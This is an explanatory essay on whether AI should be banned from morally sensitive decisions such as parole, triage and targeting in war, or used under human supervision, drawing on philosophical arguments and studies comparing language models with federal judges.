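# Banning AI from morally sensitive decisions or supervising it

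## Which decisions are morally sensitive, and how AI can be restricted in them

A morally sensitive decision seriously affects a particular person and depends on a judgment about what someone deserves or needs, or about dignity or life. Standard examples are refusing parole, denying treatment, removing a child from a family and killing in war. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now take part in all of these decisions, and legislatures, professional bodies and religious authorities have started to write rules about whether it may. A ban forbids an AI system from making a given decision, or forbids any use of AI in that decision. Under human supervision, an AI takes part and a person can examine, change or stop the result.

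As of late 2026, the leading AI systems can read a long case file, discuss it in ordinary language and write a reasoned decision. Public authorities began with much weaker tools. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The grades guided decisions on whether to charge suspects or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the European Union's institutions.

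### Testing the definition

To count as morally sensitive, a decision must seriously affect a particular person and require a moral judgment about what that person deserves or needs, which measurement alone cannot settle. Two other features help to identify such decisions. Mistakes are hard to undo, and people disagree, for respectable reasons, about the values that should decide the matter. Both are matters of degree, and they bear more on how strict a rule should be than on whether a decision qualifies.

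Parole decisions have all four features. Nobody can undo the harm if the board wrongly keeps someone in prison for months or wrongly releases someone who commits another crime. The board has to judge whether a prisoner feels remorse and has changed, and the public disagrees about how much risk to accept for one person's freedom. Part of the work is still factual, since a statistical tool can estimate the chance of reoffending. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a judge who receives such a score and must still decide whether to grant parole in the case at hand.

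Benefit refusals are more mixed, because only some require the official to judge need. Where the law gives nothing to households above a fixed income, legislators have already made that judgment, and the official only calculates whether the household is over the limit. But the EDPS also describes claims in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or in which no documents show the hardship, and there the official has to judge need. Back payment can restore the money lost to a wrong refusal, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The same welfare office may handle both calculations and judgments of need, so a rule that names only the office or the benefit will be too broad or too narrow.

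In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) gives a hypothetical example of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A woman in her early twenties arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat people of her age and sex as low risk for heart problems, so the nurse places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh calls the writing of the guidelines an original decision and the nurse's application of them a derivative one. Triage is clearly morally sensitive, but whoever writes the guidelines makes most of the judgment about need, while the nurse's decision affects a particular patient. A restriction that covered only the nurse's step would leave an AI free to write the guidelines.

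Setting a credit-card limit is usually not a morally sensitive decision, because the bank predicts repayment, can change the limit next month, and does not judge what the customer deserves. The decision may still matter in law. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. How data protection law treats a decision depends on how heavily it affects someone and whether a human took a real part in it. Whether a decision is morally sensitive also depends on the kind of judgment it requires.

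### Five degrees of restriction

The arrangements below run from the strictest to the loosest, with parole as the example.

| Arrangement | What happens in a parole case | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use at all | The board works from the file and the hearing alone | None |
| AI may inform but not recommend | An AI summarises the file and gives no advice | In the loop |
| AI recommends and a person decides | An AI proposes refusal; nothing happens until a board member signs | In the loop |
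| AI decides and a person can stop it | The refusal takes effect on Friday unless a board member intervenes | On the loop |
| AI decides and a person hears appeals | The refusal takes effect; the prisoner can ask a person to reopen it | On the loop, loosely |

Informing a decision is harder to separate from recommending one than it seems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses an older division of automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under this division, an AI can do the analysis while a person makes the decision. But analysis already involves selection. A summary that opens with the prisoner's worst breach of discipline pushes the reader towards refusal, and the label "high risk" is presented as a fact but works almost as advice.

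The human role differs in kind between the third and fourth arrangements. Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. With a human on the loop, the process reaches a decision by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override it. A mandatory signature therefore puts a person in the loop, however routine signing has become, while a period in which someone may veto puts a person on the loop. Other writers use the terms more loosely. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), for instance, places a human in the loop wherever the human keeps primary decision-making authority. The causal definition is more useful to someone drafting a rule because they can apply it simply by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

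If a parole decision requires a board member's signature and the member never signs, the prisoner stays in prison, just as after a refusal. A required signature therefore protects people only when they are no worse off without a decision. For example, a claimant keeps receiving a benefit until an official signs the order to end it.

Baum and Laux distinguish a supervisor who can act before a decision takes effect from one who reviews decisions later and corrects how the system behaves in future. Appeals don't fit neatly into either category. Like later review, an appeal comes after the decision, but it reopens the individual case, and the affected person has to know enough to request it.

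*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) traces all three labels to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* and reserves "in command" for ultimate human authority over what a system is for. Its example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. The label makes more sense as the power to choose the system's purpose and to withdraw the system, which can accompany any arrangement in which AI has a part. A rule that requires only a human in command therefore leaves open who decides the prisoner's case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a similar role "over the loop" and notes that someone who reviews aggregate performance sees harm to an individual late.

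Reserved decisions, in the middle of the table, are those where a person must take the final step, though AI may help prepare it. This rule bans AI from deciding but allows its supervised use, so someone who says they favor a ban and someone who says they favor supervision may want the same thing.

A rule can also give the AI one-way authority, which means it may grant something by itself but only a person may refuse it. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid and tests it on a synthetic population, adopts only the restriction on refusals. Its system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". One-way authority suits decisions about benefits, where a wrong refusal usually hurts the claimant more than a wrong grant hurts the public. It suits parole much less well, because a person released by mistake can injure someone else.

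These arrangements all define formal authority, but practice can differ from it, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In Durham, officers kept the final decision, yet the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its advice. European data protection law has the related concept of a solely automated decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on that law, explains this as a decision made without meaningful human intervention. A human signature alone may not take a decision out of that category.

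The person also needs real means of intervening. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output. A reviewer overrides the AI's output by replacing it with a different decision. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor with only a switch may protect people better than a clerk who approves everything at a gate, so a stricter option in the table does not guarantee a safer result.

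### Permission, responsibility and standing

Debates about AI in morally sensitive decisions often conflate whether an AI may decide, who is responsible for the decision, and what moral or legal standing the AI has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates the question of whether computers could themselves be responsible from the question of which decisions nobody should let them make.

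Standing comes in several kinds. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name. A newborn baby is a moral patient and a legal person but not a moral agent. A company is a legal person, but few people think its interests matter for their own sake.

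An AI's moral or legal standing bears on whether it may be used in a decision only if a further premise connects the two. A baby has moral standing, but nobody infers that it could sit on a parole board. A law denying AI legal personhood also leaves open whether a parole board may use an AI, since boards already use many things that are not persons. Alrawashdeh connects standing to permission through blame. In her account, which follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, moral agents are the proper targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She argues that computers are not, because they cannot grasp the weight of moral reasons without consciousness, pain and emotion. If a computer made an original decision and it went wrong, there would be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. She concludes that computers should not make original decisions.

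This conclusion is narrower than it first appears, because it would allow a computer to pass sentence. Alrawashdeh classes judges with the triage nurse, as people who implement rules that others made, and she accepts computers in these derivative decisions if a person is willing to take responsibility. Her premise about agency is also open to dispute. *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviews definitions that require much less than consciousness. One requires only that a system interact with its surroundings, act without human intervention and adapt to varied situations, and then measures its conduct against a moral threshold. Many existing systems could meet that definition, but a person they harmed would still have nobody to resent.

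### Weizenbaum and Moor

The question of which decisions to keep from computers goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's remarks into questions. He meant it as a gimmick. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private, and colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was largely a reply to that enthusiasm.

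Weizenbaum's book makes at least two arguments. The first is that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Better machines could in principle overcome this objection, but not the second. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might even get some right, but he held that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*. This argument rests on a distinction between deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, and choosing, which takes judgment, as the Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains.

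The computer scientist John McCarthy attacked the book in a review. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, reaffirmed his view that some tasks should be off limits to computers, but denied that he had set any limit on machine intelligence. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm done by a cure matters. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as objects. This is partly a psychological prediction, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his own conviction.

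In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor took the opposite approach and treated a computer's competence as something to test. A record of right and wrong answers is enough when standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but when they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, an evaluator has to examine the reasons offered for each decision. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antimicrobial drugs and could explain its recommendations. Experts found 75% of them acceptable in a preliminary evaluation. Moor argued against Weizenbaum that an outsider to human life may lack information without lacking competence, and that a computer might one day give outstanding justifications for a judicial decision. Most morally sensitive decisions fall under fuzzy standards, so on Moor's account a record of accuracy will seldom be enough to show that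 a system is fit to make them.

Moor then rejected three general rules: that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans can make more competently, or that humans cannot override. He challenged the third by imagining computer-driven cars that save many lives, with an accident rate that soars whenever people take over. He thought there was a persuasive argument for removing the override in that case. He kept one absolute prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them. For all other decisions, he held that people must keep asking how the computer's competence has been shown and why using a computer is better, because computers cause outcomes without being legally or morally responsible for them.

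Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this one prohibition is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, a tool that recommends whether to grant parole needs a threshold, and any threshold trades off unnecessary detention against crimes by people released too soon. If the system learns its threshold from past cases, it may weigh liberty against safety in a way that no legislator or parole board openly chose.

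## Reasons to keep a decision human however accurate the AI is

Some people might object to an AI refusing anyone parole even if the parole authority had published its risk threshold and tested the AI for years. Weizenbaum held that a computer's judicial decisions would rest on an unacceptable basis even when they were right. Philosophers and lawyers have since developed at least five arguments for keeping a decision human however accurate the AI becomes. Most support a reserved decision, in which a person takes the final step, but one supports only a requirement that an identifiable person answer for the outcome.

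One case can test all five reasons. A prisoner has served nine years for armed robbery and applies for release. An AI reads the whole file, refuses the application, and gives clear written reasons. Its record is at least as good as the parole board's, and every board member who later reads the file agrees with the refusal. If something is still wrong with the AI's refusal, it can't be inaccuracy.

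### Responsibility

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Combined with later work on weapons by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, the argument runs:

1. An authority may impose serious harm on someone only if others can fairly hold some person responsible for it.
2. Nobody can fairly hold a person responsible for something that person could neither control nor predict.
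3. When a learning machine decides, its makers and users lack that control, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So an authority may not let such a machine impose serious harm.

Matthias explains the link between responsibility and control through operating manuals. A manual describes how a machine will behave and so transfers control of it from maker to user. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. If a machine keeps learning, a manual cannot fully describe how it will behave. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters in use. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to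 give up such machines. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap in responsibility means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

The prohibition comes from Sparrow (2007), whose paper *Killer Robots* is about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is responsible. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system will make choices they did not foresee. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who orders shelling accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons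 to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and understand too little to deserve punishment. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

One reply is that institutions already make decisions for which no single person is responsible. A parole refusal may combine a statute, a prison officer's report, a risk score and a split vote. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot differs little from sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial, because each involves giving a task to an agent one doesn't directly control, and law and morality already regulate such relationships. Matthias himself observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The comparison is imperfect, because a soldier or a lawyer can face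 trial and an AI can't. Still, the comparison makes it hard to claim that a practice is wrong merely because nobody controlled a particular outcome.

But compensation would not tell the prisoner why the refusal happened. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a way to secure an explanation without requiring control. They separate answerability from blame. An answerable person owes an account to the people affected, who have the standing to demand one, even if the person is not at fault. Whoever sets an AI's limits can be answerable because they could have taken precautions earlier against a type of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular case. They face blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse the outcome. The AI's supplier may also be fully answerable for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect an abundance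 of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias saw.

Sparrow rejected holding the commanding officer responsible, because the officer might then be punished for the machine's choices. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent weakens the objection that this is unfair, and a duty to explain is a lighter burden than punishment. But an explanation may leave the victim with nobody to blame. Alrawashdeh thinks this matters, because being able to tell a wrongdoer "you have wronged me" helps people come to terms with harm. She thinks accusing a computer of wronging someone is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating the right to life.

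Alrawashdeh would accept a computer in a derivative decision, one that applies existing rules, if a person took responsibility for it. She counts judges' decisions as derivative, but admits that many decisions mix making rules with applying them. Parole decisions seem to do both, since a statute may tell the board to release prisoners who pose an "acceptable" risk and leave the board to settle what is acceptable.

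The responsibility argument therefore supports requiring that an identifiable person answer for the outcome. In the parole case, a named official would approve the system's limits, check its refusals and explain this one to the prisoner, but would not have to decide the case. The argument also concerns mistakes, so it gives the prisoner little reason to complain when the refusal is correct.

### Respect

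Christine Susienka thinks the prisoner has a complaint even then. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents.

1. Someone who faces a decision about their liberty, health or life deserves recognition respect.
2. This requires a decision-maker who grasps what the decision means for that person's life and personally endorses it.
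3. An AI can do neither.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI denies the person respect, even if human experts would agree with the result.

Susienka argues that a decision made by an AI lacks what she calls "bearing the moral weight". Judges and doctors owe duties to the particular people before them, and a judge who merely reports an AI's output has not met those duties. She thinks officials lose something too, because having to apply a punishment keeps them asking whether it is right, and they may stop asking if they hand the task over. Popes have made a related argument from conscience.

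She argues against AI mainly because it lacks qualities such as self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that humans share. She also objects that it judges people statistically, by their postcode or their parents' actions. This second objection is weaker, because it applies more to a risk score than to a system that reads the prisoner's whole file, and because human judges also draw on what they have seen in similar cases.

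A more serious objection is that people often fail the same test. A board member who skims a summary and signs has not borne the moral weight of the decision either. In a similar exchange about weapons, Sparrow (2016) argued in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that widely accepted weapons show no more respect. The closest parallel in criminal law is a mandatory sentence, which fixes the punishment before any judge has met the defendant.

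Susienka could agree that careless officials and rigid sentences are also disrespectful. A human decision-maker would then be necessary for respect but not sufficient, and merely signing off on the AI's decision would not be enough. She doubts that the power to override the AI would be enough either, because reviewers face pressure to agree with it and may become scapegoats when it fails.

This argument supports reserving the decision for a person who has time to understand the case. A board member would meet the prisoner, decide whether to endorse the refusal and explain it in person. The AI could still help to prepare the file. But Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best available option, and she would let people have an AI judge if they want one. Someone from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might well choose one. Because people could waive their right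 to a human decision, that right is weak support for a ban.

### Acting for the right reasons

A parole board member who understands a prisoner's situation might still refuse release out of hatred for the prisoner's religion. Most people would object to this even if the file justified refusal. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser rely on a similar reaction in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, with cases including a racist soldier whose motive is objectionable even when his actions are permissible.

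1. Whoever decides to take a life should act for the moral reasons that justify doing so.
2. An AI may make the same choice as a good person but cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So there is a serious objection to letting an AI take a life, even if it chooses as well as a person would.

This argument applies to parole only if its first premise covers serious harms other than death. That seems plausible, since a prisoner also has an interest in why the state is keeping them locked up.

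*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the three philosophers' second argument for their view that machines lack moral judgment. They argue that a computer could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce that judgment to a complete set of principles, which nobody can do. The post replies that a machine can learn from sample cases without a programmer writing out the principles. Modern language models learn in broadly this way, so the difficulty of writing morality down no longer shows that a machine can't match human choices. The objection about reasons still stands, because a system could match every choice without responding to the reasons that justify it.

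Insisting on good motives may mean accepting more mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers are only likely, not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the original argument as unsound.

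A defender can reply that an AI with no motives may still reproduce the effects of bad ones. If past boards refused parole out of prejudice, a system that learned from their decisions can repeat the pattern, and the prisoner has little reason to prefer its refusal to theirs. But this reply works only if the pattern remains in the system's decisions, and a well-tested system might show less of it than the board.

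Another response is that humans can apply their moral reasons earlier, when they choose which cases to give the AI. The philosopher Burri, whom *A case for "killer robots"* quotes, holds that a machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander uses it only in suitable conditions. A parole board could similarly mark out cases in which refusal is plainly right, such as applications from prisoners who have not yet served the legal minimum. But those cases require little judgment. Whether someone feels remorse or has changed is much harder to specify in advance, and there the argument supports keeping the decision human. The board member would have to refuse because of the danger to the public, not merely because the AI recommended it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not treat their objection as absolute, so a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

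### Reciprocity

A parole board member could commit a crime, go to prison and one day apply for parole, whereas an AI could not. This difference is central to *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson.

1. In a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves.
2. An AI cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
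3. So an AI should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors know that they could have been in the defendant's place, and in their view this makes the verdict an exercise of self-government. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins apply a similar idea to war. They argue that when soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, they give it up only to other humans.

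One objection is that roles are rarely reversible in practice. A board member with a secure job and no criminal record faces almost no risk of prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that their argument is about equal status under the law, which does not depend on equal risk.

It is harder to explain why reciprocity must apply to the judge rather than to the rule. If citizens vote to let an AI decide everyone's parole, all of them are exposed to the system they chose, and they can repeal the law that authorises it. They may also be treated more equally. MacIntosh argues that people administer law with bias and weak will, and that unbiased robots would perfect the rule of law. A defender might object that a monarch's subjects are also equally exposed to his decisions and still do not govern themselves, but those subjects can't vote him out.

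The argument is therefore more persuasive for juries, where ordinary citizens do the judging, than for boards of appointed officials. Where it succeeds, it supports reserving the final decision for someone who lives under the same criminal law as the prisoner, though an AI could help with the preparation.

### Mercy and exceptions

Now change one fact in the parole case. The prisoner has a terminal illness, and the parole rules make no provision for it.

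1. Any general rule gives the wrong result in some cases that its makers did not foresee.
2. A just system therefore needs someone with the authority to depart from the rule and take responsibility for doing so.
3. An AI may predict when people would make an exception, but it cannot take responsibility for making one.
4. So a person must keep the power to make exceptions.

The first premise goes back to Aristotle. The philosopher John McDowell, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, argued that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. Susienka takes from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding the related idea that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries decide not to follow the law when they acquit someone who has clearly broken an unjust one. *Autonomous weapons and the significance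 of choosing not to use force*, by Shany and Shereshevsky, raises the issue of restraint in war, where debate has mostly been about whether machines can follow the legal rules.

Some cases may have no right answer for an AI to find. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) gives the example of someone choosing between life as a musician and life as an accountant, where neither seems better overall. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make accountancy the better choice, but it doesn't necessarily do so. The values involved share no common scale, so the person has to commit to one of them. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate such choices give up the power to shape who they are.

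This conclusion fits personal choices better than parole. A board member who weighs a dying prisoner's freedom against the seriousness of the crime is shaping someone else's life. If two members commit to different values, prisoners with similar cases will get different answers. Kozlovski also mentions choices a society makes about its priorities, which suggests that the public should openly settle the policy on dying prisoners.

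Discretion also allows favouritism and corruption, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out in defence of automation in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023). He notes that nobody can bribe an AI and that auditors can test it on many inputs. Letting people overrule it could remove much of that benefit. He suggests allowing this only if a supermajority of human judges agrees. This would make exceptions rarer and harder to abuse, but people would still decide when to make them.

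A right to appeal to a board after an AI refuses release may not be enough. A prisoner with an unusual case may not know that an appeal could help, and an AI that learned from ordinary cases may not flag the case. The argument therefore supports requiring a person to make any decision to refuse release, but not decisions to grant it, because a prisoner who is being released does not need mercy.

### Conitzer's reasons to automate

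Conitzer gives seven reasons why people may want AI to make moral decisions, and he does not claim that they always outweigh the risks.

- **Speed:** a self-driving car may have to brake or swerve before its passenger understands the danger.
- **Scale:** nobody can review millions of small decisions about whom to show a sensitive advertisement.
- **Complex optimisation:** matching kidney donors with patients involves more combinations than people can search.
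- **Better models of the world:** an AI may predict the effects of a new drug better than its users can.
- **Transparency of process:** a fixed system is easier to audit than an official's private judgment.
- **Human weakness:** people decide badly when they are tired, ill, drunk or personally involved.
- **Cost:** a health service could spend the money it saves on a telephone hotline on prevention.

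Speed matters little in parole decisions, because a board has time to think. Scale and cost matter more. A prisoner who waits months for a hearing stays in prison, so requiring a human decision can do harm if the state does not pay for enough board members. Transparency and human weakness also count in the AI's favour, as does any advantage in predicting who will reoffend. These are reasons to want the AI's help, and they show what may be lost by keeping the decision human, but they do not refute the claim that the prisoner is owed a human decision.

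Conitzer's account of kidney exchanges also casts doubt on reserving decisions for humans. Even maximising the number of transplants is a hard computational problem, and an exchange may also want to consider patients' ages or whether they have dependents. Conitzer points out that if an AI gave a committee a shortlist to choose from, the list might leave out the best option unless the AI had already done some moral reasoning. The AI would therefore make many of the important choices before the committee made the final one.

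### What each argument supports

| Argument | Rule it supports if it succeeds | What the rule requires in the parole case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | An identifiable person who answers for the outcome | A named official explains the refusal and the precautions behind it |
| Respect | A reserved decision, which the affected person may waive | A board member meets the prisoner, endorses the refusal and explains it |
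| Right reasons | A reserved decision, unless a large gain in accuracy outweighs the objection | A board member refuses for reasons that justify refusal |
| Reciprocity | A reserved decision, with the strongest case in jury trials | Someone subject to the same criminal law takes the final step |
| Mercy and exceptions | A reserved decision for refusals only | A person considers an exception before any refusal takes effect |

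None of these arguments is enough to justify a full ban on using AI in parole decisions. Supporters of a full ban also need the premise that people cannot keep a decision their own once an AI has prepared it. Conitzer's shortlist and an example from Sparrow give this premise some support. In Sparrow's example, a fighter pilot sees icons that an AI has sorted into friend and foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the AI for the most important information. Arguments of principle cannot settle whether a parole board with an AI summary is in the same position, because that depends on how its members use the summary.

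## Comparing the AI with the human it would replace

The parole example assumed that the AI's record was at least as good as the board's. In practice, someone has to show this, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. A vendor may report that its tool predicts reoffending with 80% accuracy, but that figure means little without knowing the board's accuracy on the same prisoners.

### What a fair comparison needs

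The AI and the people it is compared with should decide the same cases with the same information. If the people get the difficult cases and the AI gets the routine ones, the AI will look better than it is. The people should also be those who would actually do the job, with their backlog and short hearings, because an ideal judge is not available.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in the kinds of mistakes. Suppose a parole board and an AI each get 80 out of 100 applications right. The board wrongly refuses 15 prisoners and wrongly releases 5, and the AI does the reverse. Choosing between them means deciding whether prisoners or the public will bear more of the mistakes. Overall accuracy can also hide discrimination, for example if a tool recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who pose the same risk.

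A fair comparison also has to consider consistency, because people in similar situations should get similar decisions whoever hears their case. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) examines 112,312 civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random. It finds that facts from a judge's biography help predict the decision, so the result depends partly on which judge is assigned. Using one AI for every case could remove that element of chance, but any systematic mistake it makes will affect everyone.

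### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail seems a good case for comparing an algorithm with a judge, because the decision depends on predicting what a defendant would do if released before trial. But Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the data come from judges' past decisions. Researchers can see whether a released defendant committed a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done, so they can't check whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge jailed.

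Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by relying on differences in how strict judges are, even though chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. They started with the people lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was known. The algorithm picked the riskiest of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and the researchers compared the resulting crime rates. In one simulation of a wider policy, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

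These are large gains in prediction, but a judge may care more about violent crime than about other offences, or may want to avoid racial disparities. An algorithm that predicts a single outcome can beat the judge on that outcome while doing worse on the others. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities too. Judges' discretion also seemed to add little in a later bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

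### When the question is itself moral

No later event will show whether a parole board was right about a prisoner's remorse or about whether he had served long enough for his crime. Researchers who want to score such judgments have to use a substitute for the right answer.

One substitute is agreement with experts, but philosophers dispute whether there are moral experts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) notes that proposals to improve people's moral judgment with AI often assume that such experts exist and that machines could have the same expertise. Another substitute is the law, which works well where a rule is clear but cannot show whether the rule is just. Researchers can also ask readers which answer they prefer, though readers may be judging the prose.

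Researchers can also test a decision-maker without knowing the right answer. They change a fact that should make no difference, such as the defendant's race, and see whether the decision changes. This can expose bias even where people disagree about what the decision should be. Someone still has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question too. Remorse usually has no bearing on whether someone committed a crime, but it matters a great deal in parole decisions.

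### Language models and federal judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which first appeared in January 2025, uses this kind of test to compare language models with judges. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. Some judges read a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others read one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either sympathetic, a man who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or unsympathetic, a man who ridiculed the tribunal. The experiment's designers considered this difference legally irrelevant.

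OpenAI's GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so only about 40% of the time. Overall, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, and the reverse was true of the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had influenced their decisions. This is a problem for Moor's proposal to test competence by examining the reasons given for each decision.

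It is less clear that GPT-4o was the better judge. Its decisions resembled those of 91 law students who had taken part in a version of the experiment, and few people would want law students to hear war crimes appeals. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge who departed from it had not necessarily made a mistake. GPT-4o also had slightly different information, because the trial judgment was too long for it and it worked from a summary it had written itself.

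A second experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an ordinary case that 61 federal judges had already decided, along with all the original documents. A woman is severely injured in a car crash and sues the friend who was driving. Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000 for pain and similar losses, while Kansas law, as it stood in the experiment, would cap the award at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

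In half of the versions, a clear rule pointed to the state where the crash happened. In the rest, a looser standard pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived. By that reading, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

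Among the other models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90%, and two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the clear rule, so a court that relied on it would have applied the clear rule consistently but incorrectly. When judges disagree, at least some litigants get the right result, and the disagreement is a sign that something needs checking.

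The judges' score also has several possible explanations. They had 50 minutes each, with no clerks or colleagues to consult. Some seem to have made simple mistakes, such as misidentifying the state where the plaintiff lived. Others may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The judges applied the cap in 31% of their decisions, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the looser standard than under the clear rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard allows only one answer, so some of the decisions counted as errors may have been proper discretion.

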